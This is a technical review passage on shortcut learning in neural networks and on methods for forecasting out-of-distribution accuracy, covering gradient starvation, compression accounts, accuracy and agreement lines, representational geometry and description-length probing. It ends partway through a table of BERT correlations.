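When a network learns one feature before another, the gap can become permanent through a process called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to any feature that a network learns faster than the others.

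Training changes a network's weights in proportion to the gradient of the loss, and an example that the network already classifies correctly and confidently contributes almost no gradient. With the usual logistic loss, an example's contribution is 1/(1 + e^m), where the margin m is the logit in favor of the correct label. At the start, m is about 0, so the contribution is 0.5. Once the fast feature has raised m to 5, the contribution is about 0.007, roughly 75 times smaller. The slower feature may still be just as informative, but the examples now contribute too little gradient for the network to learn it.

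Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with two classes of points in a plane. At first, a vertical line could almost separate the classes, and a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly so that a vertical line could separate the classes completely, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training did not change this, nor did weight decay, dropout, a different optimizer or a different architecture.

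This explains the MNIST-CIFAR result well, because the digit alone is enough to bring the loss close to zero on every training image. It explains the result for Shah and colleagues' noisy feature less well, because that feature misclassified about 5% of the training examples, and those examples should have kept producing a gradient toward the better rule. That gradient would also have disappeared if the networks had memorized those examples first, but neither group tested whether they did.

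### Counting the cost of a rule and its errors

Gradient starvation describes how a network gets stuck with a simple feature, but not how much data it would take to make the network switch. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, address this by treating learning as a form of data compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of N examples whose inputs they already have. You could first send a rule for predicting the labels and then whatever extra information is needed to correct its errors. The total cost in bits is

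total cost = L + N × c

where L is the length of the rule and c is the average number of bits per example needed to specify the label once the rule is known. The account assumes that a trained network uses whichever rule has the lowest total cost. The cost of the rule is fixed, while the cost of its errors grows with the data, so a short, error-prone rule wins on small datasets and a longer, more accurate one wins on large datasets.

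As a hypothetical example, suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and is wrong 5% of the time, while the correct rule takes 1,000 bits and is never wrong. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or about 0.286 bits per example.

| Training examples | Total cost of the shortcut | Total cost of the correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 296 bits | 1,000 bits |
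| 3,460 | 1,001 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 2,874 bits | 1,000 bits |

The switch comes at 990/0.286, or about 3,460 examples. If the shortcut were wrong only 1% of the time, the switch would come at about 12,250. If the shortcut were never wrong, as with the digits in MNIST-CIFAR, more data of the same kind would never cause a switch.

Marty and colleagues tested the account on a variant of Colored MNIST with three features: the digit's shape, its color, and a watermark in the last column of pixels. To use the watermarks, a network had to memorize arbitrary patterns, and the researchers could make this harder by adding more patterns. To estimate the length of each rule, they trained networks on increasing amounts of data in which all the other features had been shuffled. They then added up the extra loss on new examples before the network had mastered the feature. By this measure, a feature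 is simple if the network learns it from few examples.

From these lengths and the error rates, the researchers calculated the dataset size at which a different rule gives the shortest total description. They then trained networks on the full data at many sizes and used shuffling to find where the networks switched the feature they mainly relied on. Across configurations, the predicted and observed switching points were close in value and had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched more gradually than the account implies, since they could use both features to some extent near the switching point.

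The experiments also include a case where more data makes a network less robust. Reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate dataset sizes. With less data, the networks had not learned its shape well, and with more data, they relied on the watermarks instead, which were more complex but predicted the label better in training. Some problems may therefore have a range of dataset sizes large enough to rule out the simple shortcut but too small for networks to rely on the complex one.

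This theory makes the most quantitative forecast of those here, but it uses only the training history, so it could not distinguish between McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies. It requires a list of candidate features and a way to shuffle each one independently, which is easy with colored digits and much harder with X-rays. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that real features are often only partly predictive and hard to separate, so a network may blend several.

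### What counts as simple

These accounts measure simplicity in different ways: by the number of pieces in a boundary, by how quickly part of a network responds to training, and by the number of examples needed to learn a rule. The digits are simpler than the photographs by all three measures, but in other cases, which feature is simpler depends on the network and how it is trained.

Lai and Jin (2025), in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, summarize two findings about the role of architecture. Hermann and colleagues distinguished a feature's predictivity (how well it indicates the label) from its availability (the other factors that make a network likely to use it). In their controlled experiments, nonlinear networks were more biased toward available features than linear models were, particularly when deep. Teney and colleagues found that networks with random weights already favor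 functions of a certain complexity, a preference that depends on the activation function, the nonlinear step applied to each unit's output. A feature's availability therefore can't be determined from the data alone.

The optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, also matters. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, a newer optimizer that some language model developers have adopted for its speed. Muon rescales each update to a weight matrix so that the update has about the same size in every direction. In simplified linear networks, gradient descent learns features one after another, starting with the strongest, while a simplified form of Muon learns them all at the same rate.

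Dragutinović and colleagues added one pixel to each MNIST digit, at a position that revealed which digit it was. They tested the trained networks on images whose pixel indicated a different digit. The network trained with SGD more often classified these images by the digit's shape, and the one trained with Muon more often classified them by the pixel, although both were trained on the same data. When the pixel was dim, SGD gave better accuracy on digits without the added pixel, presumably because it learned the shape first. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, since SGD then learned the pixel first. Counting boundary pieces would not reveal this effect of brightness, because a pixel of any brightness needs only a simple threshold.

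A network can fail to use a feature even when its optimizer treats all directions in an update equally. Yunis trained a network on MNIST-CIFAR with Muon, an optimizer of this kind, and the network still did not use the photographs.

In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained linear networks to translate the same four items from seven input formats into seven output formats, but showed them only 14 of the 49 possible pairs of formats. SGD and the simplified Muon both fit the training data perfectly, but only the SGD network gave correct answers for the pairs it had never seen. Its shared hidden layer had a rank of about four, meaning that it used about four independent directions, one for each item. The Muon network's layer had a much higher rank, which suggests that it had memorized the training pairs separately. Anyone who knew that the task had only four underlying items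 could have used the rank to predict which network would generalize, although the researchers reported it as an explanation after testing both.

Batch size, the number of examples in each update, may also affect which feature a network relies on. Li and colleagues' theoretical model implies that gradient descent on the full dataset favors the shortcut, while SGD on small batches favors the core feature. In their Colored MNIST experiments, smaller batches reduced the networks' bias toward color, and adding random noise to the images increased it. The theory again assumes separate subnetworks for the two features, so the experiments are better evidence about ordinary networks than the proof is.

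Simplicity is even harder to judge in natural photographs, because nobody built them from separable parts. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which convolutional networks trained on ImageNet often relied on local texture, whereas people recognize objects mainly by shape. Such a network may mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of the cat's skin. If the only evidence that texture is simpler is that the network relied on it, then explaining that reliance by texture's simplicity is circular and doesn't help predict what another network will do. A prediction would require measuring how easily that kind of network learns texture and shape separately, before training it on images that contain both.

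## Forecasting image classifiers from their accuracy and from the geometry of their features

For ordinary photographs, researchers can often forecast OOD accuracy without knowing whether a network relies on texture or shape. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line* and found that, for many distribution shifts, a model's ID accuracy predicts its OOD accuracy very closely. This forecast is behavioral, since it uses only the models' answers, and it takes little work, so a forecast from internal features is worth the extra effort only where it is more accurate.

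The standard results from earlier theory only bound the difference between a model's ID and OOD accuracy by some measure of the distance between the two distributions. When that distance is large, the bound allows almost any OOD accuracy for a given ID accuracy.

### A straight line between two accuracies

Miller and colleagues trained many models independently on the same dataset, measured each one's accuracy on an ID test set and a shifted test set, and plotted the two numbers against each other. They first applied the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1, 97.7% into 2 and 99.9% into 3, so it stretches the region near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. On this scale, the models lay close to a straight line:

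Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

The table shows how well the line fits for some of the shifts. R² is the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, so a perfect fit has an R² of 1.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, new pictures collected in much the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, pictures of the same classes from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
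| CIFAR-10 | The original test pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, new photographs collected in much the same way | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW-WILDS, satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region of the world | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, animals caught on automatic cameras | Cameras in new places, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |
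| iWildCam-WILDS | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

The CIFAR-10 models, from logistic regression and nearest-neighbor methods to large convolutional networks, all followed the same line. Training a model for longer, giving it more data or changing its settings only moved it along the line.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports the slope and intercept of the fitted line, which are enough to predict a new network's accuracy. For CIFAR-10.1, another newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, the slope is 0.842 and the intercept is −0.216. If a network scores 95% on the ordinary test set, the probit transform gives 1.645, the line gives 0.842 × 1.645 − 0.216 = 1.169, and reversing the transform gives a predicted accuracy of 87.9%. A network that scores 90% on the ordinary test set should score 80.6% on CIFAR-10.1. The five-point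 difference between the two networks grows to about seven points on CIFAR-10.1.

R² can make such a forecast look better than it is. Yu and colleagues show in *ODP-Bench* that a few outliers can produce a high R² even when the other models show little linear relationship. They also note that R² is just as high when the line slopes the wrong way, and they prefer rank correlation, which measures whether two quantities put the models in the same order. Including both weak and excellent classifiers can also raise R². A line can then account for nearly all the variation and still not distinguish between two models with the same ID accuracy. For example, it could not have predicted which of the fifty copies of ResNet-50 studied by D'Amour and colleagues would do best on pixelated photographs.

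The line can also depend on pretraining. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or FMoW-WILDS stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch, but further up. On iWildCam-WILDS, the pretrained networks followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's greater variety of camera angles helped there, and that it would help less with satellite images, which are all taken from above. They didn't test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a line fitted to models trained from scratch may give the wrong forecast for a pretrained one.

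### Why a line appears

Miller and colleagues derive the line in a simple model with two equally common classes, labeled +1 and −1, and a linear classifier.

1. Each input is x = yμ + noise, where y is the label, μ is a fixed vector that carries the signal, and the noise has standard deviation σ in each of d directions.
2. A classifier with weights θ answers with the sign of θᵀx, so it is right when yθᵀx is positive. This quantity has a normal distribution with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖. Therefore Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖), which is a signal-to-noise ratio.
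3. The shift multiplies the signal by α and the noise by γ, and it moves the class centers by an amount β in a random direction Δ. The new signal vector is αμ + βΔ and the new noise level is γσ.
4. Putting these into the expression from step 2 gives Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) × cos(θ, Δ), where the last factor is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the direction of the shift.
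5. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, and the cosine is typically about 1/√d. The last term therefore nearly vanishes.

This leaves a line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. Miller and colleagues simulated this with d = 100,000, α = 0.7 and γ = 1. With these values, the cosine is about 0.003, and a classifier with 90% ID accuracy should score 81.5% after the shift. Nearest-neighbor and random-feature models followed the same line in the simulation, although the proof covers only linear classifiers.

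Step 5 requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to what the classifiers learned, and a shift that reverses a spurious feature violates this. For networks trained on Colored MNIST, the cosine is far from zero and varies with how much each network relies on color, so two networks with similar ID accuracy can have very different OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues make the same point about an adversary who chooses the direction after seeing the models.

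The linear relationship can also fail when the shift changes the shape of the noise. Suppose two classifiers both have a signal of 2 and a noise variance of 1, which gives each an ID accuracy of Φ(2), or 97.7%. The first has a squared weight length ‖θ‖² of 1. The second has a squared length of 8 because it relies on features that hardly vary in the training data and needs large weights to use them. If the shift adds independent noise of variance 1 to every input, each classifier's noise variance rises by ‖θ‖², to 2 for the first and 9 for the second. Their accuracies fall to Φ(2/√2) = 92.1% and Φ(2/√9) = 74.8%.

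Miller and colleagues found a real case that fits this account. When they added independent Gaussian noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 test images, the line fit poorly, with an R² of 0.44. When they instead added noise with the same correlations between pixels as the images, which in the theory scales all the variances equally, R² rose to 0.93.

The theory is still only a candidate explanation. It implies that a classifier with 50% accuracy on one distribution also has 50% accuracy on the other, so the line should pass through the origin, but the fitted line for CIFAR-10.1 has a clearly negative intercept. Predicting from the theory that fog preserves the line and noise breaks it also requires examining how each changes the data. An alternative account by Mania and Sra, summarized by Baek and colleagues, doesn't require Gaussian data. It assumes that a less accurate model is rarely right on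 an example that a more accurate model gets wrong. That assumption would also fail for Colored MNIST, where the less accurate grayscale network is right on many test images that the color network gets wrong.

### Agreement in place of labels

Fitting the line requires labeled examples from the shifted distribution, which developers often lack. Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line for neural networks without these labels. They used the agreement between two networks, which is the share of inputs on which both give the same answer and can be measured without labels. They plotted OOD agreement against ID agreement for many pairs of networks on the probit scale. Wherever accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

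The simplest version of their method, ALine-S, uses the agreement line as a substitute for the accuracy line:

1. Collect several networks, some labeled ID examples and some unlabeled OOD examples.
2. Measure the agreement of every pair of networks on both sets, and fit a line to the transformed values.
3. Check that the fit is good. If it is poor, accuracy is probably not on a line either.
4. Measure each network's ID accuracy and use the agreement line to convert it into an OOD prediction.

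For CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. It predicts 88.6% OOD accuracy for a network with 95% ID accuracy, close to the 87.9% from the accuracy line. The two predictions differ more for CIFAR-10.2, where the agreement line gives 87.6% and the accuracy line gives 83.6%.

ALine-S predicts the same OOD accuracy for any two networks with the same ID accuracy. A second version, ALine-D, also uses how often a particular network agrees with the others on the shifted data. Averaging the accuracy equation over networks h and h′, and subtracting the equation for their agreement, removes the intercept:

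average of Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) + a × [average of Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(ID agreement)]

Every quantity on the right side of the equation can be measured without OOD labels. Each pair of networks gives one such equation, so three or more networks give enough equations to solve for every network's OOD accuracy.

ALine-D's average error was below 1.5 percentage points on six of the eight shifts with a good linear fit. It was 2.1 points on ImageNet-V2 and 3.9 on CIFAR-10.2. A competing method based on the networks' confidence was slightly better on ImageNet-V2 and on pictures with artificial snow, but it did poorly on networks with low OOD accuracy. A developer with only one network can use checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. This gave an error of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

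Nobody has fully explained why agreement follows the accuracy line. For other kinds of models, such as random forests and kernel methods, agreement sometimes falls on a line, but the line's slope and intercept don't match those for accuracy.

Agreement also cannot reveal mistakes that all the networks share. Two networks that classified images purely by color on Colored MNIST would agree on every training image and every test image. The method would predict that their accuracy stays at about 85%, when it falls to 10%. The check in step 3 works on the benchmarks that Baek and colleagues examined, but there is no reason to expect it to catch a shortcut that every network in the collection has learned.

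### Where the line breaks

The clearest failure in Miller and colleagues' experiments is on Camelyon17-WILDS, a dataset of small tissue patches from several hospitals, where the task is to say whether a patch contains tumor. The test patches come from a hospital that is not in the training data and that stains and images tissue differently. Networks with about 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% on these patches.

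Neither averaging each type of network over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the variation. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced it considerably. Miller and colleagues suspected that patches from the same slide or hospital resemble each other too closely. They simulated this with CIFAR-10 by building test sets from altered copies of a few pictures, and OOD accuracy became more variable. This suggests that a test set with thousands of patches from one hospital may contain far fewer independent examples.

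Baek and colleagues' check would have given a warning here, because agreement between networks did not fall on a line either (R² = 0.23). ALine-D's predictions for Camelyon17-WILDS were off by 5.5 points on average, a smaller error than that of the other methods they compared, but still too large to be much help to a hospital choosing between networks.

On some data, networks with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST until they fitted every training label, and varied the share of wrong labels. Networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when few labels were wrong, but lower OOD accuracy when many were.

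They repeated the experiment with more than 400 networks on FMoW-CS, a version of the satellite data in which the region of the world is a spurious clue to the label. Without label noise, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. With 50% label noise, they moved in opposite directions among networks that had memorized all the training labels. The relationship was still positive, but weaker, among networks that had not memorized them all because of early stopping, stronger regularization or a smaller size. The spurious clue alone was therefore not enough to reverse the relationship. Because 50% label noise is extreme, the result is better evidence that the reversal can happen than of how often it will.

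Sanyal and colleagues explain the reversal with a linear classifier that has some useful features and many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label. The useful features can't account for the wrong labels, so the classifier memorizes those labels by putting small weights on nuisance features. These weights may do little harm on ID data, but if a shift moves many nuisance features toward the wrong prediction at once, their combined effect can outweigh the useful features.

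Their theorem puts a number on this. Suppose the classifier uses k nuisance features with weights between τ and M in size, and the shift pushes against them by a weighted average of at least γ. Let C be the highest score the classifier gives to any example it assigns to the positive class, and let σ measure the random variation in the shift. If C is no larger than kτγ, the classifier reverses its answer on each of these examples with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

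Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

With weights of 0.1, a push of 0.5, a highest score of 2 and σ = 1, 50 nuisance features give a Γ of 0.25 and guarantee an error rate of at least 22%, while 100 give a Γ of 4.5 and guarantee at least 99%. In the linear simulations, more training data always raised ID accuracy. When some labels were wrong, however, more data lowered OOD accuracy, because the classifier had more wrong labels to memorize and spread its weight over more nuisance features.

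Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) report in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that such reversals also occur in real data. They point out that many studies of OOD generalization select models by ID accuracy. If the relationship is reversed, these studies discard the models with the best OOD accuracy and so never observe the reversal.

### What the benchmarks leave out

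The evidence for the line comes largely from benchmarks in which no spurious feature reverses its correlation with the label between training and test. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a benchmark for spurious features, makes this point about the WILDS version of the satellite data. Label proportions differ between Africa and other regions, but the test images differ from the training images mainly in being several years newer, and the correlations that held in training do not reverse.

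*Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) draws a similar distinction for standard domain generalization benchmarks, which test a model on images from a new source. In those benchmarks, a source's style typically does not indicate the class, so a network gains little from relying on style alone. A change of style may therefore make the task harder for every network in roughly the same way. By contrast, a network can get high training accuracy from a spurious feature alone.

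Both works describe the condition that the Gaussian model requires, a shift unrelated to what the networks learned, though neither tests the accuracy line. Given that condition, the good fits in Miller and colleagues' table are strong evidence about new photographs of the same classes but weak evidence about shortcuts.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for studying provenance shift, provides more direct evidence. Provenance shift is a change in how the source of an example relates to its label, as when one hospital has far more pneumonia cases than another. Across five training runs with different random seeds, ID accuracy on the worst-scoring group did not strongly correlate with OOD accuracy on the worst-scoring group. Five runs are few, and runs that differ only by seed may have ID scores too similar to show a correlation. The size of the shift predicted OOD accuracy much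 better. OOD accuracy fell roughly linearly as the relation between source and label moved away from its training value, so a developer who knows the source of each example could measure accuracy at a few artificial shifts and estimate it at others.

### Measuring the shape of a class

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) tries to forecast OOD performance from a network's internal features, using only ID data. The paper compares its measurements to blood pressure or cholesterol, which doctors used to predict disease before they understood the mechanism.

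The analysis starts from the penultimate layer, whose activations feed directly into the final classification. Each image gives one point in the space of these activations, and the images of one class form a cloud. The object manifold of the class is the convex hull of this cloud, which contains the points and everything between them. A network classifies well if a flat boundary can separate the manifolds of different classes.

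To measure how easily two manifolds can be separated, imagine projecting them onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions. If they are far apart and compact, a flat boundary will still separate them after most of the dimensions are gone. The critical number of neurons, N_crit, is the smallest number of dimensions at which separation still succeeds at least half the time. Chou and colleagues use a formula that breaks it into three quantities:

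N_crit = P × D_eff / [Ψ_eff × (1 + 1/R_eff²)]

Here P is the number of manifolds. The effective dimension D_eff is roughly the number of directions of variation within a class that matter for separating it from others. For randomly placed spheres, it is their dimension. The effective radius R_eff is the spread of a class relative to the distance of its center from the origin. The utility Ψ_eff lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the network has compressed a class without making it much easier to separate. It approaches 0 as the manifolds shrink to single points.

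The formula follows from how the three quantities are defined. The calculation draws a random vector many times, and each time it finds an anchor point in each manifold, the point that matters most for separating the manifolds in that draw. It then splits each anchor point into the manifold's center and a deviation from that center. Let A be the average squared length of the random vector's projection onto the anchor points, which equals N_crit. Let B be the same average for the deviations alone, and let C be B after a discount that is larger when the deviations are small compared with the centers. Then:

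- D_eff = B/P
- 1 + 1/R_eff² = B/C
- Ψ_eff = C/A

Substituting these into the formula gives B / [(C/A) × (B/C)], which is A. The formula therefore divides separability into parts. It doesn't imply that any part will predict OOD performance, so Chou and colleagues had to test that by experiment.

### New classes and a new readout

Miller and colleagues tested each network as it was, on new images of the classes it had learned. Chou and colleagues mostly used OOD to mean classes the network had never seen. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, froze its features, and trained a new linear classifier, or readout, on those features to recognize new classes, such as those of CIFAR-100. The OOD score is the readout's accuracy. It measures how much useful information the features contain about other objects, but not which features the network used for its original answers.

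The main sweep covered five families of convolutional networks and two optimizers, SGD and AdamW, with four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds for each combination. All the networks fitted more than 99% of their training examples and scored between 88% and 95% on the CIFAR-10 test set, but their accuracy on the new classes varied widely.

ID accuracy had only a weak and inconsistent correlation with this OOD accuracy. Effective dimension and utility predicted it well across architectures, and networks with lower values did worse. The participation ratio also predicted it well. This older measure of how many directions a cloud varies in ignores whether those directions matter for classification. The result held for deeper and shallower networks, for both optimizers, when the new classes came from ImageNet, and when Chou and colleagues measured the manifolds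 on training images instead of test images. Numerical rank, another count of the directions in use, predicted OOD accuracy well in most cases but failed in a few, including one deep network trained with SGD.

Higher effective dimension predicts better OOD generalization, even though, by the formula, lower dimension makes classes easier to separate. A network that keeps only the few directions it needs for ten classes has probably discarded information that would distinguish other classes. Comparing dimension makes sense only between networks that have already reached similar ID accuracy, because untrained networks have very high dimension and generalize poorly.

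Chou and colleagues interpret low dimension and utility as signs that a network relies on a small set of overspecialized features, as in shortcut learning. They did not establish this connection in their experiments, because they neither planted a spurious feature nor checked which features the compressed networks used. A network could compress its classes heavily while keeping only the right features.

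They also ran a test like Miller and colleagues', using corrupted CIFAR-10 images and the original readout. ID accuracy was the best predictor, though not in every case, and the relation between compression and poor OOD performance did not hold. Accuracy is therefore the better predictor when the images change but the classes stay the same, and geometry is better when the classes are new.

### Twenty pairs of pretrained networks

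For a more realistic test, Chou and colleagues took 20 ImageNet architectures from the public library of the widely used machine-learning framework PyTorch. The library offers two sets of trained weights for each architecture, and the newer set always has higher ImageNet accuracy. When one set had both higher dimension and higher utility, each by more than the measurement error, the researchers predicted that it would do better on new tasks. Otherwise they made no prediction. They then trained new readouts for nine other image collections, which included flowers, cars, food, aircraft and skin lesions.

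The rule yielded a prediction for 14 architectures, favoring the older weights in 13 and the newer weights in one. Across the nine collections, it was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. For one RegNet architecture, choosing weights by ImageNet accuracy would have given worse results on both cars and aircraft. The newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7% but lowered accuracy from 54.0% to 40.5% on cars and from 40.4% to 23.0% on aircraft.

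Chou and colleagues compare the 73% with 37% for choosing by ImageNet accuracy, but the 37% appears to cover all 20 architectures. On the 126 comparisons where the geometry yielded a prediction, choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have been right about 32% of the time. Always picking the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126, or 67%. The geometric rule did only slightly better than that, mainly because it correctly picked the newer weights for one architecture, a WideResNet. However, nobody would have known in advance to prefer the older weights, whereas the geometric rule came from the earlier experiments on CIFAR-10.

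The successes are also unevenly spread:

| Architectures with a verdict | Correct predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eight RegNets | 58 of 72 | 81% |
| Three vision transformers | 12 of 27 | 44% |
| MobileNet, ResNet and WideResNet | 22 of 27 | 81% |

More than half of the verdicts come from one family of architectures, whose members probably had similar training recipes, so the verdicts are not 14 independent tests. The rule did worse than chance on the vision transformers, and for the largest one it was right on only one of nine collections. The initial sweep had included only convolutional networks.

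The rule's success also depended on the type of new task. It was right for 13 of the 14 architectures on flowers but only 4 on pets. ImageNet contains many dog breeds, so the pets are much closer to the training data, and it makes sense that ImageNet accuracy was the better guide there.

Chou and colleagues tried other geometric measures and combinations, which had success rates of 62% to 76%, so this pair of measurements is not special. The advantage also shrank when they fine-tuned the whole network on flowers or cars instead of training only a new readout. Both sets of weights then reached similar accuracy, though the older set sometimes learned faster at first.

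### The data each forecast needs

The methods differ in what a developer has to collect before making a forecast.

| Forecast | Data from the new distribution | Other requirements | Suitable shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy line | Labeled examples, to fit the line | Several comparable models | New images of the same classes |
| Agreement line | Unlabeled examples | At least three neural networks or checkpoints | The same, if agreement is on a line |
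| Manifold geometry | None | Networks with similar ID accuracy | New classes with a new readout |

The method in the first row requires less if someone has already published the line. For example, a developer with a new ImageNet classifier can predict its accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from its ordinary test score alone. No such line exists for a new hospital or a new camera. If the developer collects labels there to fit one, they can use the same labels to measure the network's accuracy directly, so the line is useful mainly for forecasting the accuracy of later models.

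A few unlabeled examples can also help a forecast based on a network's features. *Neural Coherence* (Guiroy, Richter and colleagues, 2025) uses them to choose a checkpoint from a long training run. The method summarizes the activations in every layer at each checkpoint, separately for images from the training distribution and images from the new task. It treats training as useful for the new task while the two summaries change in a compatible way, and selects the checkpoint where they begin to move in opposite directions. Guiroy and colleagues report good choices from as few as five unlabeled images. The method relies on performance on the new task rising to a single peak and then falling, and it does not estimate the peak's height.

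Geometry has a similar limitation, since it ranks networks without predicting their accuracy. It works best when a developer wants to recognize new classes, but a forecast is less necessary there, because the developer needs labeled examples of those classes to train the readout and can set some aside to measure the result. In that setting, geometry is mostly useful for narrowing down a long list of pretrained networks before training a readout on each one that remains.

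## Forecasting which feature a fine-tuned model will use from how easily it can be read out

A developer who can name the core feature and a likely spurious one can try to predict which one a network will use. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to do this for a language model before fine-tuning it.

The motivation for this work was a puzzle in the HANS results, where a model relied on a worse feature even though it had access to a better one. The worse feature is lexical overlap, and the heuristic based on it is right on 90% of the MNLI training examples to which it applies. The better feature is who did what to whom, which would give the right answer and which probes can recover from BERT's activations with more than 90% accuracy.

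One proposal is that a fine-tuned model's choice between features depends on how extractable each one is. A feature is more extractable if a probe needs less data or a shorter description length to read it. The model should use the more extractable feature unless its training data contain enough counterexamples. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that Hermann and Lampinen found something similar for images in 2020. When two features were equally predictive, networks typically came to represent the one that was easier to decode linearly before training.

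### Measuring extractability in bits

A probe's accuracy is a poor measure of extractability because a probe can learn a task that has nothing to do with the network. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained probes on ELMo, an older language model, to identify parts of speech. As a control, they also trained probes to predict a random tag assigned to each word, which a probe can learn only by memorizing. On the lowest layer, the probes scored 96.3% on the random tags and 93.7% on the real ones.

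Description length puts the two tasks in the right order. It is the number of bits needed to send someone a set of labels when they already have the network's activations, the same picture of learning as compression that Marty and colleagues used. The online version works as follows:

1. Split the labeled examples into blocks. Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubles the total sent.
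2. Send the first block without a model. With K possible labels, this costs log₂ K bits per example.
3. Train a probe on everything sent so far. The receiver can train an identical probe, so there is no need to send its weights.
4. Use the probe to encode the next block. A label to which it assigns probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is almost nothing for a confident correct prediction and one bit for a coin flip.
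5. Repeat until all the labels have been sent, and add up the costs.

A hypothetical example has 800 yes-or-no labels and two features that a probe can eventually read equally well. The percentages are the probabilities the probe assigns to the correct label.

| Block | Cost of the easy feature | Cost of the hard feature |
|---|---|---|
| Labels 1–100 | 100 bits (no probe yet) | 100 bits (no probe yet) |
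| Labels 101–200 | 7 bits (95%) | 74 bits (60%) |
| Labels 201–400 | 3 bits (99%) | 64 bits (80%) |
| Labels 401–800 | 6 bits (99%) | 6 bits (99%) |
| Total | 116 bits | 244 bits |

The final probes are equally good, but the hard feature takes more than twice as many bits because the probe needed more examples to learn it. For ELMo's lowest layer, the real parts of speech took 173 kilobits and the random tags took 302. Voita and Titov got similar results with a second method, which counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights directly.

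### The ratio and the counterexamples

Lovering and colleagues divide the description length of the spurious feature, MDL(s), by that of the core feature, MDL(t). A ratio above 1 means the core feature is easier to extract. If the easy feature in the example above were spurious and the hard one core, the ratio would be 116/244, or 0.48, and we would forecast that the model will use the spurious feature.

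The forecast also depends on how many training examples contain the spurious feature without the core one. The shortcut gives the wrong answer on these examples, so they are evidence against it. Lovering and colleagues varied the share of these examples in the training data from 0% to 50%.

The first experiment used small networks trained from scratch on sequences of ten numbers, where the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was 1.26, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples. When the core feature was that the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was 0.001, and the network kept making errors even with many counterexamples. The other two core features had ratios of 0.001 and 0.002, so this experiment provides little evidence about intermediate cases.

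The main experiment tested BERT, three other pretrained language models (RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2), and a simpler network built on GloVe word vectors. The models judged whether sentences were grammatical. In one task, the core feature was agreement between subject and verb, and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" is a counterexample, because "lawyer" is singular but the sentence is ungrammatical. Lovering and colleagues built 20 such pairs of features, with a wide range of ratios between the bits needed to extract the spurious feature and the bits needed to extract the core one. For BERT, in one set of sentences about missing objects, the spurious feature, sentence length, took 28 bits and the core feature 443, a ratio of 0.06. In another set, where the spurious feature was whether all the nouns were singular,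 the ratio was about 11.

A revised version of the paper, *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pretrained Models* (2021), compares these measurements with each model's F-score, averaged across all the proportions of counterexamples. The F-score is a measure of accuracy that counts both misses and false alarms. The table gives rank correlations.

| Model | Ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t) | Difference MDL(s) − MDL(t) | MDL(t) alone | MDL(s) alone |
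|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79 | 0.96 | −0.72 | 0.65 |
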